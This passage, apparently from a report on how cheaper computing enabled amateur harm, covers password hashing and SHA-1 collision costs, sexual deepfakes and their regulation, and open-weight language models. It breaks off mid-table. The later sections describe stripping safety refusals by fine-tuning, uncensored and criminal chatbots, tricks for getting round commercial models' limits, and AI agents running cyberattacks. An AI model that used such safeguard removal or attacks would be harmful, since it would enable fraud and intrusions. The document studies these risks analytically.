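Crypt used a fixed amount of computation per hash, so it became weaker as computers got faster. Provos and Mazières designed bcrypt, which they published in 1999, so that administrators could increase that amount over time. Each hash has a work factor, and raising it by one doubles the computation. If computers double in speed every 18 months, raising the work factor by one at the same interval keeps the login time and the attacker's search time about the same.

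The table above shows bcrypt at cost 5. At cost 12, each guess takes 2^7, or 128, times as much work, so Gosney's cluster would make about 550 guesses a second and take about 380,000 years to try every eight-character password.

A slow hash function also slows the site, which must compute a hash at every login. The operating-system security group Openwall notes that the function can be only as slow as users will tolerate. It also warns that crackers gain an advantage if they can test many guesses in parallel faster than a server can check a single login. Crackers gained this kind of advantage over servers when they moved from processors to graphics cards.

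A slow hash doesn't protect a user with a bad password. At 71,000 guesses a second, Gosney's cluster could try a 250,000-word dictionary against one user in three and a half seconds. But a slow hash does make it much harder to attack many users at once if each has a separate salt, because the dictionary must be hashed again for every account. Running it against 6.4 million accounts would have taken the cluster about 260 days. With unsalted SHA-1, the dictionary needs to be hashed only once for all the accounts, which takes a few millionths of a second.

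LinkedIn had stored passwords as unsalted SHA-1 hashes, 13 years after bcrypt appeared and 33 years after Morris and Thompson explained salting. Others had fallen behind too. Poul-Henning Kamp, who wrote the md5crypt function used by the FreeBSD operating system, declared it unfit for further use only in June 2012, when a graphics card could test nearly a million guesses a second. Gosney's cluster reached 77 million guesses a second.

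Administrators had long been slow to act. Around 1990 Daniel Klein proposed a program that would reject weak passwords as users chose them, partly because many sites were reluctant to install helpful new system software. Tom Perrine, another security specialist, complained that Unix had depended on crypt for over 30 years and that vendors tended to dismiss a weakness as theoretical until somebody released a working attack. Changing hash functions is also awkward because a site doesn't know its users' passwords. It must either wait for each person to log in before making a fresh hash or wrap the old hash inside a new one.

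### A cost forecast that can be scored

SHA-1 was used for digital signatures as well as for storing passwords. A digital signature normally covers the hash of a document rather than the document itself. If a forger can produce two files with the same hash, called a collision, a signature on the harmless file is also valid for the other. Researchers had known since 2004 or 2005 that SHA-1 collisions were possible in theory, but not when somebody could afford to produce one.

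In *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?*, Schneier (2012) published a projection by Jesse Walker of Intel of what it would cost to find a collision. Walker assumed that the best known attack required 2^60 SHA-1 operations of 2^14 processor cycles each, or 2^74 cycles in total. A server delivered about 2^61 cycles a year, so the attack needed 8,192 server-years, which would cost $2.77 million at Amazon's rental price of roughly $350 a year. Assuming that computing power per dollar would double every 18 months, which cuts the price to a quarter every three years, Walker concluded that organised criminals could afford a collision by 2018 and a university project by 2021.

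The forecasts for 2017 and 2020 below are interpolated along Walker's curve.

| Year | Forecast | Later estimate or actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000 to $120,000, projected from a partial attack |
| 2017 | $280,000 | $100,000 to $500,000 for part of the work |
| 2020 | $69,000 | $11,000 |

The 2015 figure came from researchers who had broken the core of SHA-1 in ten days on 64 graphics cards. Schneier said he had thought his numbers were accurate given what he knew in 2012, according to Threatpost's *Practical SHA-1 Collision Months, Not Years, Away*.

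Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017), in *The first collision for full SHA-1*, produced an actual collision using about 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-card time, spread over many machines. People quoted costs of $100,000 at Amazon's cheapest rates and $500,000 at normal ones, but Ts'o (2017), in *Google announces practical SHA-1 collision attack*, thought those figures covered only the graphics-card phase. If so, the total cost was higher, and Walker's estimate of $280,000 may have been too low for that year.

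By 2020, Walker's cost estimate was much too high. In *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, Leurent and Peyrin put the cost of a collision at $11,000 on rented gaming cards. They also carried out a chosen-prefix collision, which is harder and lets the forger choose how each file begins. It took 900 cards two months and cost $75,000, though they estimated that a cleaner run would cost $45,000. Walker had predicted that a collision would be within reach of a university project about a year later than it was.

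The forecast was accurate partly by luck, because its errors roughly cancelled out. One reader of Schneier's blog pointed to software that needed only about 2^8 cycles per operation, which would make Walker's estimate more than 50 times too high. In the other direction, another reader objected that Amazon's cheap server was about ten times weaker than the one Walker described, and the 2017 attack took the equivalent of 2^63.1 operations, nearly nine times as many as Walker had assumed. Together, those two errors would make the estimate about 85 times too low. Walker had invited corrections and warned that the model left out graphics cards and better attacks.

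Better attacks made the biggest difference between 2017 and 2020. Leurent and Peyrin cut the work on a graphics card from 2^64.7 operations to 2^61.2, a factor of 11. At their rental prices, the 2017 method would have cost about $125,000, nearly twice the forecast. Cost forecasts have to allow for better methods as well as cheaper hardware, and methods improve in jumps whose timing is hard to predict.

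Public dates can also leave out what governments do in private. Stevens and colleagues recount that Flame, espionage malware found in the Middle East in 2012, carried a signature forged with a secret collision attack on MD5, an older hash function. Researchers have linked Flame's makers to a state.

A patient amateur can probably now afford to produce a simple SHA-1 collision. Following Leurent and Peyrin, drand's *How many 5090 to break SHA1* (2025) estimates that this takes 3.5×10^18 SHA-1 computations. Gosney's 2012 cluster, at 63 billion a second, would have needed about 21 months. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that went on sale in January 2025 for about $2,000, makes over 300 billion NTLM guesses a second in Hashcat benchmarks, so one card is now nearly as fast as all 25 in Gosney's cluster.

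## Deepfakes: from research demonstrations to one-click apps

A deepfake is a picture, video or sound recording, made with machine learning, that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did. Unlike password cracking, which needs a stolen list, deepfakes can be made from material that most people post online themselves. Amateurs have mostly used the technology to make sexual images of women without their consent, so this section focuses on when that harm became widespread. Face-swapped sexual video counts as widespread here once 10,000 such videos are on public websites.

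### Face swapping

Pablo Garrido and colleagues presented an automatic system for replacing a face in a video in June 2014. *Automatic Face Reenactment* (2016) explains that the system searched a short recording of one person for the frames whose expressions best matched another person's performance, then warped those frames and blended them onto the second person's face. The team tested it on a 3.4 GHz processor, typical of an ordinary desktop computer. Tracking the face took about four seconds a frame, so a 22-second clip at 25 frames a second would have taken about 37 minutes, plus a few more for matching and blending. The results were passable, with 32 viewers giving them an average rating of 3.25 on a scale of 1 to 5.

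So amateurs could afford the hardware for face swapping as soon as the method existed. What they lacked was a program.

Two systems from 2016 came closer to what later spread. *Face2Face* (Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues, 2020) describes one that copied an actor's expressions onto someone else's face in real time, using a webcam and a desktop computer with an Nvidia Titan X, a gaming card that had gone on sale for $999. It changed the person's expressions but not their identity. *Fast Face-swap Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Korshunova, Shi and colleagues, November 2016) describes a neural network trained to turn any face in a photograph into Nicolas Cage's, using about 60 photographs of him from the internet. Training on a Tesla M40, a data-centre card with the same processor as the Titan X, took two and a half hours for small images and 12 for larger ones.

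On 2 November 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" opened a forum for sexual videos with celebrities' faces swapped in, according to Know Your Meme. The method used free machine-learning libraries. One network learned to reduce a face to a compact description of its pose and expression, and two others each learned to redraw one person's face from that description. To swap the faces, users fed the description of one person's face into the network trained to redraw the other's. Each new pair of faces required new training, so users needed hundreds of pictures and hours of computing.

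FakeApp, a free desktop program, followed on 8 January 2018. According to Zeus News' *FYI*, a copy of an article from The Register, it required an Nvidia graphics card, three to four gigabytes of disk space, hundreds or thousands of pictures and several hours of training. The developer wanted to reach people without a technical background. The Next Web (2018) reported that the Reddit forum had 15,000 members by 25 January. Reddit closed the forum in February, but copies of the program were already on other sites.

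Deeptrace, a company that sold deepfake detection, made the first systematic counts of deepfake videos. It found 7,964 online in December 2018 and 14,678 seven months later, 96% of them pornographic. If growth was steady, the number of pornographic videos passed 10,000 around March 2019. Deeptrace counted only videos on sites it knew about, so the true date may be earlier.

### What each tool made unnecessary

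| Tool | Pictures of the victim | Skill | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit code, late 2017 | hundreds | some programming | Nvidia card | hours |
| FakeApp, January 2018 | hundreds or more | installing a program | Nvidia card | hours |
| DeepNude, June 2019 | one | none | a PC | seconds |
| Web services, by 2020 | one | none | a phone | seconds to minutes |

FakeApp removed the need to program, but a brief clip still took eight to 12 hours to process, according to Dazed's *The crackdown on AI-assisted fake porn is starting*, and few private individuals had enough pictures online to train a network on.

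DeepNude removed most of the remaining barriers for amateurs by moving the training from the user to the developer. Its programmer trained a network once, on thousands of photographs of naked women, and sold the finished program for $50. A user supplied one photograph of a clothed woman, and the program produced a fake nude image of her. Cole (2019), in *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman*, found that it worked only on women and drew a woman's body even when given a picture of a man. The program invented what the clothes hid, but the images looked real enough to humiliate someone.

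Journalism Design's *DeepNude Chronologie* dates DeepNude's release to 23 June 2019. The makers said they had launched the software "several months ago", according to *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019), so the June date may refer only to the download that went viral. They withdrew the software on 27 June. In a statement quoted in the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*, they wrote, "The probability that people will misuse it is too high." Poynter (2019) reported that the code was still on a popular hosting site in July. The same article describes a 27-year-old woman in Singapore who had found a faked nude of herself on a sex forum.

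Web services then let people make deepfakes without a powerful computer of their own. The operator runs the model on rented processors and spreads the cost over many customers, so a teenager with an old phone can use an expensive graphics card for a few seconds. Deeptrace, by then renamed Sensity, found that users of a chat bot built on DeepNude's code had publicly shared fake nudes of at least 104,852 women by the end of July 2020. A face-swapping site drew an estimated 6.7 million visits in one month of 2021, according to Input's *Activists deplatformed a deepfake porn app, but others remain*. It went offline a day after a magazine described it, but others took its place. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) cites investigations that found over 100 undressing apps in Apple's and Google's app stores.

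### Image generators and cloned voices

In April 2022, OpenAI showed DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers, behind a waiting list and content filters. About four and a half months later, on 22 August, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which made pictures of similar quality. Stability AI's chief executive put the cost of training at about $600,000, or roughly 200 times the budget of an amateur with $3,000, but amateurs could run the finished model on a gaming graphics card.

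Amateurs soon began fine-tuning image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants on two public repositories, made to depict particular people, 96% of them women. Making one took as few as 20 pictures, and 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Later users can download a variant without training their own, as they could with DeepNude's network.

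Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) report in *From Celebrities to Anyone* that running a common image model at home takes eight gigabytes of memory, while a video model takes 24, which many users still can't afford. Even so, about a third of the sexual deepfakes they collected from one forum in early 2026 were videos.

Of the harms that followed Stable Diffusion, investigators have dated child sexual abuse imagery best. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, first saw AI-made examples in spring 2023, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). That September its analysts examined one month of posts on a single dark-web forum and judged more than 2,500 AI images to be realistic and criminal. If 1,000 such images a month counts as widespread harm, AI-made imagery reached that level within 13 months of Stable Diffusion's release.

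Voice cloning spread in a similar way, though there is less evidence. In June 2018 Google researchers imitated a voice from a few seconds of speech. A year later a student in Belgium published a free version that ran on one graphics card. The earliest well-known fraud came in March 2019, when the head of a British energy firm sent about €220,000 to criminals after a call that seemed to come from his German superior. The firm's insurer blamed voice software, but nobody published proof. By January 2023 a web service let anyone clone a voice cheaply, and within days users of an anonymous message board were making fake recordings of celebrities reading out abuse. A year later a political consultant arranged calls to New Hampshire voters in a fake Joe Biden voice. The man who made the recording told NBC News that it had cost a dollar and taken under 20 minutes.

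No count of cloned-voice fraud is reliable enough to show when it became widespread. Victims can rarely tell a clone from a human mimic or a bad line on the phone, so surveys of how many people have received such calls depend on respondents' guesses.

| | Face swaps | Undressing | Image generators | Voice cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | June 2014 | no separate date | April 2022 | June 2018 |
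| Amateur affordability | June 2014 | about November 2016 | August 2022 | June 2019 at the latest |
| Packaged tool | January 2018 | June 2019 | autumn 2022 | January 2023 at the latest |
| First recorded harm | November 2017 | July 2019 at the latest | spring 2023 at the latest | March 2019, probably |
| Widespread harm | about March 2019 | July 2020 | September 2023 | no firm date |
| Lag, affordability to widespread harm | 4 years 9 months | 3 years 8 months | 1 year 1 month | unknown |
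| Lag, packaged tool to widespread harm | 1 year 2 months | 1 year 1 month | about 1 year | unknown |

The date for undressing is November 2016 because that is when researchers published pix2pix, the image-conversion method that DeepNude used. They could train some versions in under two hours on a single gaming card. In that column, harm counts as widespread once 100,000 women have been pictured. The thresholds differ between columns because nobody counted the same thing in each case, so the near-identical lags in the last row are partly luck. Still, a tenfold error in any one threshold would probably move its date by a year or two at most, because the numbers were growing so fast.

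The figure of 4 years 9 months for face swaps is the least certain. If the 2014 system is too crude to count, counting from Korshunova and colleagues' November 2016 network gives 2 years 4 months.

### Counting the abuse

Sensity's count of deepfake videos reached 85,047 in December 2020, nearly 11 times the count two years earlier, a doubling every seven months. After that, counting videos became a poor way to measure the spread of deepfakes, because undressing services produce still pictures that often circulate in private chats.

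Over 41 days in early 2026, Cui and colleagues found 24,105 sexual deepfakes on one anonymous forum, where users post a photograph and ask someone else to alter it. They report that 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities, against 4.7% in earlier studies. Some of that increase comes from the choice of site, because the best-studied earlier forum allowed only celebrity targets. The software that separated celebrities from others was also only 88% accurate in a test. In a poll of users of the 2020 chat bot, 63% had already said they were mainly interested in women they knew. A few people on the forum made many of the deepfakes, and the most active made 780.

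Surveys can count victims without researchers having to find the pictures. The peer-reviewed study *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2% said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake of them. That figure misses people who never learned about the image, and it may include some who wrongly suspected a deepfake. The survey also left out children.

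The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has the most careful figures on AI-made sexual abuse images of children, since its analysts look at each image and apply British law. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports 4,586 realistic AI-made images in 2025, 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the charity recorded. The charity also found 3,443 AI-made videos, up from 13 in 2024. The images and videos total 8,029, 14% more than the year before, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

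Those numbers imply a total of about 7,040 in 2024, nearly all of it still images, so the count of stills fell by roughly a third in 2025 while videos multiplied. The count of stills rose again in 2026. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports 6,310 images in the first half of the year, 40% more than the 4,512 for all of 2025. Using the annual report's 4,586 instead would make the increase 38%. The 6,310 figure excludes videos, as InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) notes.

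The count fell by a third and then its pace nearly tripled, so it probably reflects more than the number of offenders. The IWF records what people report and what its own analysts find, and one large collection can shift a year's total. Its analysts also have to recognise an image as artificial, which they say has become harder as the pictures have come to look more ordinary. The trend also depends on what is counted. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports that contain AI material, which rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025, while the number of still images fell.

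The charity also helps under-18s in Britain get sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026, 420 of their requests concerned images they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of the fakes may have been made with ordinary photo editing. But the requests came from children who knew of a picture and asked for help, so the figure is close to a count of actual victims, though it is low because it leaves out those who didn't know or didn't ask.

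American figures are far larger and much harder to use. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which takes reports from technology companies, received 4,700 that involved generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse images while scanning material collected for training AI models. AI hadn't necessarily made those images, so the rise of more than 200-fold in two years doesn't measure growth in generated imagery.

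### A large company's product

In December 2025 xAI let its chatbot Grok edit pictures on X, the social network owned by the same group. Users could reply to a woman's photograph and publicly ask Grok to put her in a bikini. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. At about 270,000 images a day, Grok would have needed less than an hour and a half to match the number of deepfake videos Deeptrace found online in 2019.

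The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images. Its definition included people in swimwear or underwear, and it didn't check the requests used to generate the images, so an unknown share showed invented people or people who had consented.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, used a narrower test. They sampled 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and examined about 50,000 in which it had made an image. They used an AI model to find cases where a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and got one, and people checked the results. About 3% of the 50,000 qualified. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals, and 81% of all targets appeared to be women. X had restricted the editing feature by then, but the two studies' definitions differ too much to show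 how far the restrictions helped.

Fontana and colleagues point out that making and sharing such an image used to take four steps: getting a tool, finding a picture of the victim, generating the fake in private and posting it somewhere. On X, a single reply did all of that on xAI's hardware, and the victim's followers could see the result. The surge came from a company's decision to offer the tool to hundreds of millions of people, free and with weak limits. Neither cheaper computing nor a new ability explains it, because amateurs had been able to get the same pictures from undressing sites for years. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X in early 2026.

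### The political fakes that experts expected

Many experts in 2018 were more worried about elections. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron warned that a fake could swing a vote if it appeared too late for anyone to debunk it. Vox's *Deepfakes and fake media are coming for our memories* (2018) describes how BuzzFeed used FakeApp that April to make Barack Obama appear to deliver a warning about fakes in the voice of the comedian Jordan Peele. Some researchers made a bet, which *IEEE Spectrum* reported in June, on whether a deepfake of a candidate in that autumn's US midterms would get more than 2 million views before somebody exposed it, and none did.

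Something like the scene Chesney and Citron had imagined happened in Slovakia in September 2023. Two days before the election, a faked recording spread online in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka appeared to discuss how to rig the vote. His party lost, but the race had been close all along, and nobody has shown that the recording decided it.

About half the world's population lived in countries that voted in 2024. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found 16 AI fakes or falsehoods that went viral in the British election, and 11 in the French and European elections together. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes that *Wired* had collected from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, some of which were candidates' own translated speeches. They thought most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without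 AI. Meta said AI content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation its fact-checkers rated. These counts include only fakes that somebody noticed, and they can't rule out persuasion in private chats, but deepfakes in the numbers forecast in 2018 would have been hard to miss.

Women in politics faced sexual deepfakes on a large scale. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a 2024 search of eleven pornographic sites that found tens of thousands of items depicting 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women.

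Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements for the midterms of November 2026, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab, citing Poynter. These figures imply that they spent only about $60,000 in 2024, so the ratio mostly reflects how low the starting point was. Much of the material replaced stock footage, but some was deceptive, such as an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. More than 70% of the 220 videos that the Wesleyan Media Project had found by 11 October carried no disclosure, according to Fortune.

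Sexual deepfakes became widespread 14 months after FakeApp's release, and political ones after 8 years 10 months. The difference arose partly because a sexual fake can hurt its target even when nobody believes it. The political figure is based on well-funded campaigns, so there is still no date for widespread harm from political deception by amateurs.

### How far the law trailed

When FakeApp appeared, no law specifically covered machine-made fake videos, according to Bustle's *A fake porn app lets people put celebrities' faces in videos*. Virginia was the first American state to act, extending its law on sharing intimate images to cover faked ones from 1 July 2019, eight days after the release of DeepNude.

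| Law | In force | Time since the Reddit forum opened |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia: sharing | 1 July 2019 | 1 year 8 months |
| England and Wales: sharing | 31 January 2024 | 6 years 3 months |
| US Take It Down Act: publishing | 19 May 2025 | 7 years 6 months |
| England and Wales: making | February 2026 | 8 years 3 months |
| US Take It Down Act: platforms' duties | 19 May 2026 | 8 years 6 months |

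The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery". The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Platforms had a further year to set up a process for victims to request removal. They must now take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these removal rules.

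Face-swapped videos were already widespread in March 2019. The federal crime took effect 6 years and 2 months after that date, and the removal duty 7 years and 2 months after it. The duty meets a need. Fontana and colleagues report that when researchers tested X's reporting system before the duty existed, complaints about non-consensual sexual content led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints about such images worked quickly. But the Act punishes only publication, so it doesn't cover someone who makes an image and keeps it private.

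The law was much faster where an existing rule could be applied. Britain had banned realistic computer-made images of child abuse in a 1994 Act, long before any generator could produce them, so prosecutors didn't have to wait for a new offence. By October 2026 it was also illegal there to adapt or distribute models for making such images. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission announced that a 1991 law on automated calls covered cloned voices just 18 days after the fake Biden calls to New Hampshire. Texas passed a new law while deceptive deepfake videos of candidates were still rare, making it a crime from September 2019 to publish one within 30 days of an election.

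It is too early to say what the federal law has achieved. In one early test, cited by Fontana and colleagues, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) followed three forums where people make these images and found that activity did not fall after new US regulation came in.

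## Open-weight language models: from release to harmful fine-tuning

Language models, like image generators, reached amateurs once somebody published or leaked the weights. Their capability is harder to define, because a language model does many things and each new model does more. The first models that people could run at home wrote passable scam emails and simple programs, and the dates below are for that level of ability. The ability to break into a network unaided came much later.

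Harm counts as widespread here once investigators can trace 1,000 victims a year to amateurs using open-weight language models.

### Why fine-tuning costs so little

Developers train a language model on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six floating-point operations per parameter per token, so the amount of computation grows with the amount of text. Meta trained the smallest version of its LLaMA model, with 6.7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. Researchers at Stanford University then fine-tuned it into Alpaca, which follows instructions like a chatbot. They trained it on 52,000 short examples three times over, for a total of roughly 20 million tokens.

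| | Training LLaMA 7B | Fine-tuning it into Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1 trillion tokens | about 20 million tokens |
| Compute | 4×10^22 FLOP | about 8×10^17 FLOP |
| Time on Nvidia A100 processors | 82,432 hours | 24 hours |
| Cost at $4 an hour | $330,000 | about $100 |

LLaMA had already learned grammar, facts and some programming from the trillion tokens, so the examples only had to teach it to answer a request instead of continuing the text. Fine-tuning took about 50,000 times fewer operations than training but only 3,400 times less processor time, because the short run used the processors much less efficiently. The Stanford team also spent just under $500 to generate the examples with an OpenAI model, bringing the project's total cost to less than $600.

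Training Alpaca still took eight data-centre processors. A method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) made the same job possible on one gaming card. LoRA keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to each large table of them. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16.8 million numbers, while a typical correction consists of two strips of 4,096 by 8, which together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Within days of Alpaca's release, a programmer used LoRA to reproduce it in a few hours on an RTX 4090, a card that sold for $1,599.

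### The leak and the first copies

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, CyberScoop reported. On 3 March, one week after Meta began taking access requests, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, according to *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted a lot of personalised spam and phishing.

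| Event | Date in 2023 | Time since the leak |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA runs on a laptop | 10 March | 7 days |
| Alpaca | 13 March | 10 days |
| Alpaca reproduced on one gaming card | mid-March | about 2 weeks |
| WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, an early version with refusals removed | early May | about 2 months |

*Runaway LLaMA* notes that Stanford held back Alpaca's weights while it talked to Meta about releasing them. This hardly slowed anyone down, because the team had published its training examples and code, and others could repeat the work for about $100.

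Meta trained the original LLaMA only to continue text, so it had no refusals to remove. Many of the instruction-following versions learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers, which their makers used as training examples. Hobbyists who found the refusals annoying then made versions without them. Anyone with modest skill and money can undo the safety training of an open-weight model.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, traced how such models descend from one another on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. They examined 17,104 models, classed 11,598 as uncensored, and confirmed this for all 84 they checked by hand. Twenty-five had over a million downloads each. But download counts are a poor guide to how many people intend harm, because the most popular model, with 19 million, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, which simply continues text and which many legitimate developers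 build on.

### Criminal chatbots

Sellers began offering chatbots to criminals soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of criminal forums, quotes an advertisement from the first quarter of 2023 for an alternative to ChatGPT that would help with illegal work. WormGPT, the best known of these products, was on sale by July 2023. FraudGPT followed within weeks at $200 a month.

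WormGPT's seller claimed to have built it on GPT-J, according to Lin and colleagues. The volunteer group EleutherAI had published that model in June 2021, and its six billion parameters fit on a good gaming card. WormGPT therefore appeared about two years and one month after amateurs could afford to run its claimed base model, and less than eight months after ChatGPT's release. GPT-J hadn't changed in the meantime, but ChatGPT had shown a mass audience what such a program might be good for and created a market for anything that sounded like an unrestricted version.

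Much of that market offered little more than a name. Hughes and colleagues report that the apparent developers of one much-publicised criminal chatbot, which also ran on GPT-J, eventually withdrew it and blamed the press. They told forum members that anyone could get the same results or better by bypassing ChatGPT's restrictions. Most forum discussion of these products was requests for free access and speculation about what they might do. People who had tried them complained that the code didn't work unless the user was already an expert.

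Some of the products worked. An earlier study, led by Zilong Lin in 2023, identified 212 criminal services running on eight underlying models. The researchers got into some of them and obtained phishing emails, fake websites and basic attack code. Packaged tools for writing scams therefore existed by 2023, but there is little sign that they turned beginners into hackers.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which investigates hackers for the company, reported another case of false advertising. The seller of a toolkit called Xanthorox promised a private, self-hosted AI for making malicious software, but the toolkit passed requests to several commercial products, including Google's Gemini. Criminals were struggling to build custom models. Google shut down the accounts it had linked to the toolkit, which would not have been possible with a self-hosted model.

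### OpenAI's attempt to make the worst version

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers tried to build the most dangerous version an attacker could make. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and more than a million dollars' worth of computing. This attacker couldn't train such a model from scratch but could do a great deal of further training.

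The team worked on the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b. Further training cut its refusals of harmful requests to nearly zero without making it worse on general tests. They then trained one version on specialist biology questions, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking contests, in which players break into deliberately weak software to find a hidden string.

They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

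In biology, the retrained model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and below it on the rest. It beat the human experts' score on long written answers but couldn't match experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In separate tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's model with a browser. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already matched or nearly matched the released version of gpt-oss.

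The hacking version barely improved. It still scored below o3, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from running slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with security knowledge. The researchers estimated that the hacking version would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but somebody would probably notice them on a live system.

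According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in either field, even with this training. This was one reason OpenAI released the model.

The experiment is reassuring about amateurs in one respect, since its hypothetical attacker had hundreds of times their budget and OpenAI's own training software. But it measured test scores, mostly on harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. It didn't measure whether a novice could get further in a laboratory with the model than without it. The researchers also had little training data, none of it on real undiscovered software flaws, and used fairly simple software around the model. They acknowledge that better tools or more training on biology texts might have brought out more capability. They didn't retrain the rival open models in this way, so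 the comparison understates what an attacker could do with those models.

Even if every developer shows that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last open one, the small increases can add up to a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this and say developers should also consider absolute risk. Worst-case tests of one model also go out of date once someone publishes a more capable one. Open models improved quickly at hacking. About 15 months after gpt-oss failed on all five simulated networks, AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly level with a strong closed model from June 2026 on a different set of networks.

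### What criminals have done with language models

Hughes and colleagues did the broadest study of ordinary cybercriminals. They collected 97,895 forum threads that mentioned AI from November 2022 to December 2025, read about 3,200 closely, and later added material up to July 2026. Forum members mostly used language models to fill spam websites, run social-media bots and chat with the victims of romance scams. The models saved experienced programmers some time, but beginners got more use from the ready-made attack scripts already circulating on the forums. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a model to find a new software vulnerability. In early 2026 many members started using Anthropic's Claude, though mainly for ordinary programming.

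Ladish's 2023 prediction was therefore partly right. Spammers and scammers did adopt the technology, but mostly through mainstream chatbots rather than large numbers of LLaMA copies. From late 2024, forum members found that tricks for getting around commercial models' restrictions usually stopped working within days. Some switched to open-weight models, where a working trick keeps working, but found them worse, slower and in need of powerful hardware.

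Reports from companies that investigate break-ins are more alarming, and they became more so during 2026. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group thought criminals had made no breakthrough in AI tools. In May, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first case in which the group believed criminals had used AI to develop attack code for a previously unknown flaw. The code bypassed the second login step of a popular administration tool, though the attacker first needed a valid password. Google may have stopped the gang before it could use the code on a large scale.

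In September, CyberInsider reported another of Google's cases, in which one attacker took less than six hours to build and launch an automated operation that stole thousands of passwords and access keys. By then, Google had still not seen anyone automate the whole process of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real targets. In November, Google reported what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The system exploited flaws that already had fixes (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*), and it left plenty of traces.

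Other companies found similar cases. Cawley (2026), in *Experts warn of the first documented case of 'agentic ransomware'*, describes an attack that a language model ran from start to finish and that lost the data it had encrypted. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who used 12 AI agents against organisations, including Taiwan's emergency services, in 11 countries. A lone operator may have years of training, however, and so not be an amateur in the sense used here.

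Anthropic rated the danger of activities by people it had caught using its models for cyber operations. The share of these people rated medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% in under a year. The rise is consistent with a real increase in ability, but the share also depends on which users the company catches.

Evidence from forums conflicts with incident reports partly because the two cover different people. Public forums attract beginners and small-time fraudsters, while big companies hire investigators after serious intrusions. Hughes and colleagues also point out that security companies have an incentive to present a small experiment as a major trend. However, the data from Hughes and colleagues end in July 2026, so they don't cover the attacks reported that autumn.

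Neither kind of evidence says much about open weights in particular. In the cases below, investigators or sellers gave some indication of the model.

| Case | Did it work? | Model behind it |
|---|---|---|
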